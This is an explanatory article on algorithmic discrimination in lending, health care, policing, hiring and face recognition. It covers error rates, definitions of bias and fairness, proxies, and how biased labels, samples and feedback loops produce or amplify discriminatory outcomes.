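# Algorithmic discrimination: how errors spread, what fairness means, and when automated decisions dominate

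## What does it mean for an algorithm to discriminate?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system scores, ranks or classifies people in a way that disadvantages them because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. The law restricts treating people differently based on such characteristics, which are called protected attributes. Most of these systems are statistical, meaning they estimate something unknown about one person from patterns in the records of many others. Lenders, employers and advertisers use them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) also lists uses in pretrial detention, immigration detention, screening families for child maltreatment, and welfare eligibility.

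Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict later performance equally well for different groups. Research on discrimination by algorithms grew rapidly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

### From past records to a decision

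In an invented case, Ruth, a self-employed courier, asks a bank for £10,000 to buy a van. The bank has records of 50,000 loans from the past ten years. Each record contains features, facts the bank knew when the customer applied (income, debts, time in the current job, earlier missed payments), and a label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Here the label is default, which the bank has chosen to define as three missed payments in a row.

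A learning algorithm is a general procedure for finding patterns. It uses these pairs of features and labels to produce a model, which is a formula that turns any applicant's features into a number. When people complain about "the algorithm", they usually mean the model. Ruth's number, or score, is 27%. If the model is good, about 27 in every 100 applicants with that score would default, but the score doesn't show whether Ruth would be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry similarly points out that a 70% score for the risk of reoffending can be accurate even if the person who received it never reoffends.

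The bank needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a default costs the bank £4,000 on average, while turning away a customer who would have repaid costs it £1,000 in lost profit. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, lending has an expected cost of 4,000 × p and refusing has an expected cost of 1,000 × (1 − p), so refusing is cheaper once p exceeds 20%. This calculation includes only the bank's losses, not what Ruth would lose if she were refused. The bank sets its threshold at 20%, and the system flags Ruth as a likely defaulter. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that this threshold makes the fewest mistakes overall.

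The last step is the decision. A loan officer might weigh the score against other things, but many banks would simply refuse.

Before any of this arithmetic began, the bank had chosen profit as its goal, default as the outcome to predict, and yes or no as the only possible decisions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a lender could also offer a longer loan at lower interest, and that the mathematical definitions of fairness don't cover whether the available options were acceptable. The definitions also don't cover how people came to apply. If the bank's advertising never reached one part of town, an even-handed model would not change that.

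### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, and that we know whether each of them would repay it. A real bank can't know this, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In this table, a "positive" is a person the system flags as a likely defaulter, so being a positive is bad for the applicant.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
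|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, loan refused | 120 true positives | 120 false positives | 240 |
| Not flagged, loan granted | 80 false negatives | 680 true negatives | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here, 200 of 1,000 people would default, so the base rate is 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, here 120 of 800, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 120 of 240, or 50%. The false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value, which is also 50% here.

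The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, here the 120 reliable borrowers whom the bank refused, but different denominators. The false positive rate divides that number by everyone who would repay, FP/(FP+TN), which gives 15%. The false discovery rate divides it by everyone flagged, FP/(TP+FP), which gives 50%. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives both formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mistakenly defines the false positive rate as a share of those predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate.

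The two figures also answer different people's questions. A reliable borrower wants to know how likely the bank is to refuse her anyway, and that is the false positive rate. The bank, which can see only its own flags, wants to know how many of the flagged people would really have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues associate rates of the first sort with the people under assessment and rates of the second sort with the decision maker. (Their own lending example counts repayment as the positive outcome, so there a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults. Anyone comparing published error rates has to check which way round the author has set things up.)

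Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. The system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, or 80%, and a bank that lent to everybody would also be right 80% of the time. But the two policies make different mistakes, so the system's mistakes cost the bank £440,000, while lending to everybody would cost it £800,000. If the bank raises the threshold, it flags fewer people, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

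Even the full table counts every wrongful refusal equally, whether the loan was for a degree or for a holiday home. It also treats each case as separate, although refusing one member of a family may damage another's ability to repay. To use the table to look for discrimination, someone has to draw it up for each group and compare the results, and they have to choose which groups to compare. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women in the United States. The plaintiffs could not establish sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, because Black men had not. A bank that checked its error rates separately by sex and by race could also miss discrimination against Black women.

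### Bias as error and bias as a charge

If the tables for two groups differ, many people will call the system biased. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, and note that there are many standards. An estimate is statistically biased if it systematically misses the true value, while a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. A system can be biased in either sense without being biased in the other.

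Statistical bias often involves no moral bias. If a bank's forecast of how much cash its machines need is 5% too high every weekend, the error is systematic, but it isn't unfair to anyone. Statisticians sometimes choose a biased method on purpose because its estimates vary less on small samples.

The reverse case is harder to see and matters more. Suppose that employers in Ruth's town have long underpaid women, that women there default more often as a result, and that the model predicts their default rate exactly. An engineer would find no statistical error, but someone could still object that the bank is penalizing women for what employers did to them. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. They argue that even if we could measure crime perfectly, the data would be unbiased only in the statistical sense, because crime rates also reflect social conditions, including how a society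 defines crime.

The two standards can conflict, and developers may accept statistical bias to avoid moral bias. Danks and London imagine developers who train a system for allocating health care on data that depict the population as it ought to be, because data on the population as it is would help preserve an injustice.

Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" has an innocuous sense as well as a pejorative one. Thomas Kelly holds in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* that it does. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a loaded coin biased in the innocuous sense and a partial referee biased in the pejorative sense, and says that both systematically depart from a norm or standard. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. This disagreement matters little for algorithms as long as anyone who alleges bias names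 the standard that the system has failed to meet.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published one of the earliest analyses of bias in computer systems. They used "biased" only as a moral criticism, for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes isolated injustices and systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly. They then classified biases by origin.

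Pre-existing bias comes from people and institutions and exists before the system does. If the bank's staff had always marked down applications from one district, and a programmer wrote that habit into the software, the software would have a pre-existing bias. Technical bias comes from the design or limits of the software. A program that handled applications in alphabetical order until the month's lending budget ran out would disfavour people called Young, even if nobody intended it. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A model that the bank built for salaried employees may misjudge couriers like Ruth, whose income is irregular. Danks and London describe something similar when a hospital system is moved from a research centre to a rural clinic, which may lack the resources its designers assumed.

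The technical category is the contested one. Catherine Stinson argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) that learning algorithms have statistical biases of their own, well known to researchers, which can lead to morally significant ones, and that an algorithm suited to one task or dataset may be biased in another. She is disputing a common defence of algorithms, that they only process what they receive and so any bias must lie in the data. The defence fits many cases, but the alphabetical queue shows that it doesn't hold as a general rule.

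### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is a narrower idea than bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry starts with a generic definition, under which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a person because of a trait that the person has. A rule or policy, such as a height requirement, can do this, so discrimination doesn't require dislike. A model's score combined with a threshold is a rule for treating people, and it can discriminate in the same ways as other rules.

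An algorithm can discriminate directly or indirectly. Discrimination is direct when a decision or rule takes account of a person's protected attribute and the person fares worse as a result, as when a bank adds five points to every woman's risk score. It is indirect when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute still leaves people who have it worse off than people who don't. For example, an employer may discriminate indirectly by hiring only people with a high-school diploma in a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school.

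Intention does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, as the encyclopedia's examples show. A manager who sincerely rejects sexism may still mark women down because of an unconscious bias, which is direct discrimination without intent. Another manager, who wants to get rid of women, may dismiss everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, which is deliberate but indirect discrimination.

Software further blurs the line between direct and indirect discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many features, each only weakly correlated with sex, can together predict it with high accuracy, so a model that isn't given a person's sex may behave much as if it were. In the extreme case, a neutral criterion picks out all the members of a group and nobody else. The philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen think this is neither direct nor indirect discrimination, and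 propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination.

Some philosophers deny that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. The dispute is over what it means to disadvantage women "because" they are women. If "because" refers to somebody's reasons, a rule that nobody adopted with women in mind does not do this, but if it refers to causes, the rule may. Benjamin Eidelson objects that the causal reading is far too broad, since a government that failed to raise spending on schools would count as discriminating against every group that depends on them most. That is a fair objection to calling such conduct discrimination, and Eidelson accepts that there can be good grounds for prohibiting it anyway. But a definition confined to reasons would leave out much of what people complain about in algorithms. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says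 that accidental indirect discrimination is probably more common in AI decisions than the intentional kind. European law covers such cases without requiring intent, and the US legal term for them is disparate impact.

People also disagree about whether a justified rule can be indirectly discriminatory. Suppose a fire brigade really needs tall firefighters. Some would say its height rule is not indirectly discriminatory, while others would say it is, but that the brigade has a good enough reason for it.

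### Systems that allocate and systems that represent

Ruth's bank hands out something that people want. Researchers call the harm of a refused loan or a lost job allocative, and distinguish it from representational harm, which can also come from systems that translate, search, caption photographs or write text. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite a search engine that returned more pictures of men than of women for the query "doctor", and image-tagging systems that labelled female doctors as nurses.

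In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) link representational harm from language models to the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. They name three kinds of output that can entrench one: stereotyping, which treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else; demeaning, which disempowers a group by marking it out as different; and erasure, which denies or plays down real differences, as in the claim that bisexuality does not exist. They distinguish the output from its effects in the world, because it is unclear what a study has measured when it does not separate the two.

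The distinction between allocative and representational harm depends more on how a system is used than on the system itself. The same language model can cause allocative harm when it ranks job applications and representational harm when it writes a story about a surgeon. Allocative harm has received more attention so far. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of published measures for assessing AI systems, counts 198 that signal allocative harm and 104 that signal representational harm.

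Representational harm is also harder to fit into a table of true and false positives. Katzman and colleagues regard it as harm to the standing of a whole group, so there is no refused applicant to count. It can also occur without any errors. Some tagging systems tend to describe men in photographs by their profession and women by their appearance. Even if every tag were correct, the pattern would still present women as people to look at.

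## How does a flaw in the data become a discriminatory decision?

A model reproduces patterns in its training data, so it can disadvantage a group even if nobody who built it meant to. The label may mismeasure the outcome more for one group than for another, or the sample may contain too few of a group's members. The records may also be accurate but reflect past injustice against the group. A better label can correct a mismeasured outcome, and more data can make up for missing members, but neither would help when accurate records reflect injustice.

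### When the label is further off for one group

Decision makers rarely have data on exactly what they want to know. A law school wants students with a talent for legal reasoning, but it can't observe that talent before they arrive, so it relies partly on an admissions test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the gap between the talent and the test score measurement error. Some error is unavoidable, and it need not favour anyone. It becomes a problem when it is larger for one group. If managers overlook a man's occasional absences but call a woman unreliable for the same number, a model that learns from their references will rate women as less reliable.

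Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol Northside heavily and detect 40% of its offenders, but they detect only 20% of Southside's. They never arrest an innocent person. The records then show 40 offenders in Northside and 20 in Southside. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk of offending at 4% in Northside and 2% in Southside, although the true risk is 10% in both.

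Testing the model in the usual way won't expose the mistake. A developer who sets aside some of the records and compares them with the predictions will find that about 4% of Northside residents and 2% of Southside residents have a recorded offence, as the model predicted. But if the police watch everyone whose predicted risk is above 3%, they will watch all of Northside, including 900 people who have done nothing, and miss all 100 offenders in Southside.

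The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. Northside's 4% could come from a true rate of 10% and a detection rate of 40%, but 5% and 80% would give the same result, and so would 20% and 20%. The records can't distinguish between these possibilities. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the same point about data in general: several causal explanations can fit one dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments or outside knowledge. Here, a survey asking residents about the crimes they had suffered might help. Ten times as many arrest records would not, because the twofold difference would remain. (If the police then sent more patrols to Northside, the next year's records could show an even larger difference, which is a feedback loop.)

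For this reason, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson and others object to using arrest records in tools that predict reoffending. One alternative is to count only arrests for violent crime, which many researchers think depend less on where police patrol. If police detected 60% of violent offenders in Northside and 55% in Southside, the false difference in risk would shrink from 100% to about 9%. But the model would then predict only violent crime, so a court concerned about burglary would need another way to predict it.

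### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label is in US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools.

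Outside researchers can seldom see how a commercial system works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trying to predict, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

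The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, assuming they would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

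However, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The explanation is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain this gap. The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they don't measure how much each contributes. As with the two districts, the recorded number depended both on what mattered, illness, and on how much care an illness led to, which differed by group.

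To find out how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three excluded race, and only the label differed.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
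| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could still defend predicting cost, though the researchers note that these programmes work by preventing medical crises rather than by reducing costs generally.

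The study's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers started with the original scores and repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% is therefore the result of closing the whole health gap at the threshold, while a model trained on a different label reached 26.7%.

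Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

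The number of chronic conditions isn't a perfect label either. A patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients have worse access to care, the count may understate their illness too. That would make the true gap larger than the one in the study. The ideal label would also be how much each patient would benefit from the programme, not how sick they are, because the sickest patients may not always benefit the most.

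### When the sample contains too few of a group

Even when every label is correct, a model can be unreliable for a small group. Ruth's bank might have records of 1,000 borrowers, 950 with salaries and 50 couriers like her, in the same proportions as its customers. If 20% of each group default, an estimate of the default rate from these records will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points for salaried borrowers and about 5.7 for couriers. Chance patterns are also more likely with so few cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few borrowers called Jamila happen to have defaulted, and a lender's model gives the next Jamila a lower score because of her name.

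Small groups also have little influence on which rule the model adopts. Suppose an irregular income signals trouble among salaried customers but means nothing among couriers. A rule that allowed for this might judge five more couriers correctly and ten more salaried customers incorrectly. It would raise accuracy for couriers by ten percentage points and lower it for salaried customers by about one. But a training procedure that minimizes total errors would reject the rule because it makes five more errors overall.

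"Representative" data can mean two things. A sample may match the population, as the bank's does, or it may contain enough people from every group for the model to work equally well for all of them. The second standard may require collecting far more records from a minority than its share of the population would suggest, especially for a minority within a minority.

Face analysis is the standard example. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test such software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, and women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the first. A product could fail on most darker-skinned women and still do well on such a test. They therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and classified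 each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. In 2017 they used the photographs to test products that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Share misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
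| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Looking at sex and skin type separately would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, about half its error rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone doesn't explain its errors. These error rates are the share of each group that the software got wrong, although the paper describes them as one minus the positive predictive value.

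The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the study does not prove that unbalanced data caused these errors. It is nevertheless often cited as proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the two researchers traced the errors to training data with too few women and too few darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru did test one other explanation, that the African parliaments' photographs were of lower quality. They repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistent in lighting and pose and included people of many skin types, and all three products still did worst on darker-skinned women. They hypothesize, plausibly, that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

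Equal numbers of women and men in the training data might not have been enough, because the women pictured could still be unrepresentative. Other researchers attributed part of the gap between women and men to the use of celebrity photographs. Famous women tend to wear more make-up than other women, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female and misjudged women who wore less.

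All three companies released new versions within months. By August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company.

Police mostly use face recognition for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive in this task means matching someone to a stranger's picture. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities remain in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even though different products now lead the rankings. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, the highest it found in the research behind a London police pilot of face recognition on officers' phones. CaraComp sells face-matching software and is a secondhand source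 for this number. Any such rate also depends on how close a resemblance the police require for a match.

In November 2026, Britain's inspectorate of constabulary warned that the software police use to search for faces in stored images is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Some users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. A higher error rate does the most harm when officers act on a match without checking it. But we can't tell from error rates alone whether small samples, poor images or something else caused the disparity.

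### When the records are accurate

A bank can penalize people for an earlier wrong, as with the underpaid women in Ruth's town, even if it has plenty of data on every group and a correct record of every default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States, where Black people have lower incomes and less wealth on average than white people. If income and wealth predict repayment, a model will give Black applicants lower scores on average, even if it has no information about race, and collecting more records would only confirm the pattern. The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls acting on such a prediction "compounding injustice" when earlier discrimination produced the gap.

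Human loan officers also judge people by their pasts, but a learning algorithm can use far more data and find patterns that a person would miss, so it can pick up more traces of past injustice. It may also make those traces easier to see. For example, a bank that finds its race-blind model refusing Black applicants at a much higher rate has learned something about the society it lends in.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of a model learning from past choices. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had begun building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the software on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers neutralized those terms, but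 they couldn't be sure the software wouldn't learn to penalize others, and the company later disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so there is no evidence that it kept anyone from being hired.

The shortage of women in the data may not be enough to explain the result, though people often cite it. If the software was learning which applicants Amazon had hired, the word "women's" would have counted against an applicant only if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men, however few women had applied. If the software was instead scoring résumés by their resemblance to those of existing staff, the shortage could have been enough. Amazon did not publish the details that would settle this.

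The case also shows that a record's accuracy depends on what it is used to measure. Amazon's files may have recorded perfectly whom it had hired, but they could still have been badly wrong about who would have done the job well, because they contained nothing about how the rejected applicants would have performed. An employer that treats "hired" as "good at the job" makes the same kind of mistake as the hospital that treated cost as a measure of illness.

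### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

Removing race or sex from the data, an approach that researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not correct these flaws. The health-care algorithm already excluded race, but its label still understated illness among Black patients. Deleting a column also would not add faces to a sample that has too few, or change the hiring decisions a company made ten years ago.

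Other features can also supply the missing information. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men and 100 features, each of which applies to 60% of women and 40% of men. A guess at someone's sex based on one feature will be right 60% of the time. If the features are otherwise unrelated, the majority guess across all 100 will be right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, but datasets may also contain much stronger clues. If women have worse recorded outcomes, training will lead the model to give weight to features that are more common among women, because doing so reduces its errors. The model doesn't have to work out anyone's sex as a separate step.

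Deleting the district from the data can even make predictions worse for the group the deletion is meant to protect. Suppose researchers survey Northside and Southside and learn who really offended. In Northside, 60 of the 960 residents without a police record are offenders (6.3%). In Southside, 80 of 980 are (8.2%). A clean record is stronger evidence that someone hasn't offended in Northside, because the police there catch more offenders. A model without the district will give everyone with a clean record the average risk of 7.2%, which is too high for Northside. If the developer removed the district because most Northside residents belong to a minority, the change would disadvantage those residents.

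Kusner and Loftus point out that most data carry traces of discrimination. The number of previous offences, for example, may reflect biased policing. A developer therefore has to choose between keeping such data and deleting them, which would leave almost nothing to predict from.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection to the idea of deleting sex from the data. Suppose a model learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. Societies steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that being a likely mathematics student is part of what it is to be male in such a society. If so, a model that uses the degree is still using sex, even though the data has no column for sex. Naftali Weinberger disagrees, and argues that researchers can still isolate the effect of sex by studying the signals of it that a decision maker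 receives. On either view, the practical problem remains, because the mathematics degree may also show that somebody can program.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

If deleting race and sex from the data isn't enough, the next step might be to ban their proxies, the features that stand in for them. That requires a way to tell which features are proxies. Accounts of what makes a feature a proxy disagree about two examples: a lender's use of postcodes in a racially segregated city, and a hiring model, loosely based on a real case, that marks down graduates of five women's colleges.

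On the simplest account, statistical fit, a feature is a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with the protected attribute. The women's colleges show that "strongly" is ambiguous. If there are 10,000 applicants, 3,000 of them women, and 60 women and no men attended the five colleges, then everyone the model marks down is a woman, and the fit in that direction is perfect. But only 2% of the women went to those colleges, and the correlation between attending one and being a woman is about 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Postcodes may fit better in both directions if most residents of certain areas are Black and most Black residents live in those areas, but they would fit poorly in a less segregated city. The account therefore needs a cut-off but provides no basis for choosing one.

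The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a 1979 case about Massachusetts's preference for military veterans in civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but many men weren't veterans, and partly for that reason the court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex. It also found no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference to exclude women. This suggests a different account, in which a feature becomes a proxy when somebody deliberately uses it to pick out a group.

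That account suits some online advertising. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes how Facebook used algorithms to assign its users an "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude people on that basis. Almost anyone would agree that a landlord who used the category to hide an advertisement from Black users was using a proxy. But when a learning algorithm selects the features, nobody may have such a purpose. On that account, the women's colleges and the postcodes would both be acceptable as long as no one had chosen them to disadvantage women or Black people.

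Under a third account, based on information value, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. To test the women's colleges, an employer could compare their graduates with other women. If the graduates do no worse, then knowing the college adds nothing to knowing the applicant's sex, and the college is a proxy. This test is appealing because it stops an employer from getting around a ban on using sex by substituting a feature that carries only the same information.

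On this account, postcodes aren't proxies for race either, because they also reflect wealth and income, which help to predict repayment among people of the same race. Many people would find this hard to accept. The conclusion follows largely from the word "only", since a feature that carries even a little information of its own doesn't count as a proxy. If "only" were replaced with "mostly", more features would count as proxies, but the problem of choosing a cut-off would return.

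Hellman asks why the feature picks out the people it does. On this account, a postcode is a proxy for race if housing discrimination is part of the reason that Black people live in some areas and white people in others. This seems to explain why postcodes trouble people more than their statistics would justify. It may also cover the women's colleges, since some of them opened when leading men's colleges refused to admit women, although women who attend them today have chosen to. But past injustice has also shaped income, wealth and schooling, so a lender that had to avoid every feature with such a history would have little left to judge applicants by.

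Which account is better depends on the purpose of banning proxies. If the ban is meant to stop employers from discriminating by sex indirectly, information value is the best test, and it can identify the women's colleges as proxies without outlawing every feature that differs between women and men. If the ban is meant to stop lenders from extending the effects of housing segregation to credit, postcodes must count as proxies for reasons that no measure of correlation can explain.

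## When does a system enlarge the bias it has learned?

A model can turn a modest disparity in its data into a larger one in its outputs, which researchers call bias amplification. Suppose that two-thirds of the people pictured in kitchens are women, and that software has to label each person's sex from pictures too blurred to give any clue except the kitchen. If it labels a random two-thirds of them "woman", it will be right 56% of the time. If it labels everybody "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. Training for accuracy will favour the second rule, so the software will label 100% of the people as women when only 67% are.

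Clearer pictures can remove the amplification. Suppose each face gives a clue to the person's sex that is right 60% of the time. Someone in a kitchen who looks male is still more likely to be a woman (57%), so the most accurate rule ignores the clue and labels everybody "woman" as before. Once the clue is right more than two-thirds of the time, the most accurate rule follows it. With a clue that is right 80% of the time, the software would label only 60% of the people as women, which is below the actual share of two-thirds.

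The exaggeration comes from turning a probability into a yes or a no. A score of "67% likely to be a woman" would be correct for every blurred picture. Similarly, suppose Ruth's bank knows only whether applicants are couriers or salaried, and that 25% of couriers and 15% of salaried applicants default. With its 20% threshold, the bank would refuse every courier and lend to every salaried applicant. A 10-percentage-point gap in default rates would become a 100-point gap in refusal rates, although both scores are right.

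### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the first measurements in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using software that labels several related things in a photograph at once. One model identified the activity and who was doing it, for 212 activities, and another identified the objects in view and the person's sex, for 66 kinds of object. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84% of the people the first model labelled as cooking in new pictures. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% in the training pictures to 12% in the model's labels.

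On average, the imbalance grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Where one sex already made up more than 70% of the training examples, it grew by 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the effect varied a lot between activities.

To find out what causes the variation, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative. They controlled how often the inverted images showed one class of object instead of another, and the models had to name the class. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models could already tell an inverted image from a normal one but couldn't yet recognize much else. When the models had to detect inversion instead, with the object class as the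 group, early training reduced the bias.

Hall and colleagues concluded that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class. The kitchen example fits this, because the room is easy to see and the person's sex is not. Very small models amplified bias because they relied on the easy signal, and amplification rose again in the largest models. The setting that amplified bias least was not the most accurate, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification. The experiments used two classes and two artificial groups, and they don't claim that the results carry over to text or to recommendations.

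Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) use "amplification" in a different sense in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They measure the gap in error between two groups, and compare its size when one model serves both groups with its size when each group has its own model. They show mathematically, for simplified models, that sharing a model can widen the gap even if the groups are the same size. Stopping training earlier can help, but using a larger model does not close every gap.

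Measured amplification also depends on what the researcher compares the output with. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written prompts. Women made up 25% of the engineers in its training data but 10% of those in the pictures it generated. Across 62 occupations, the imbalance between women and men appeared to grow by an average of 12.6 percentage points.

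However, people who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unusual for the job, as they did for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. A prompt that asks only for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention sex. In the training pictures with those captions, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the output. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points. The mismatch between prompts and captions had accounted for about two-thirds of the original figure.

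Even the remaining amplification may not be a fixed property of the trained model. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) left a later version of Stable Diffusion unchanged and varied only the number of steps it took to produce a picture. With more steps, the share of pictured lawyers who fitted the male stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. In smaller models trained on data with a known imbalance, changing a setting that controls how closely the output follows the prompt could push the disparity above or below that of the data.

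### When decisions shape the data

This kind of amplification needs only one round of training. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions also shape the data it later learns from. Suppose Northside and Southside now have equal crime, but police records happen to show 11 incidents in Northside and 10 in Southside. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrol finds one crime a day, and nobody records crime anywhere else. The count will be 12 to 10 after one day, 41 to 10 after 30 days, and 376 to 10 after a year. Anyone who trusted the records would then believe that Northside had 97% of the crime.

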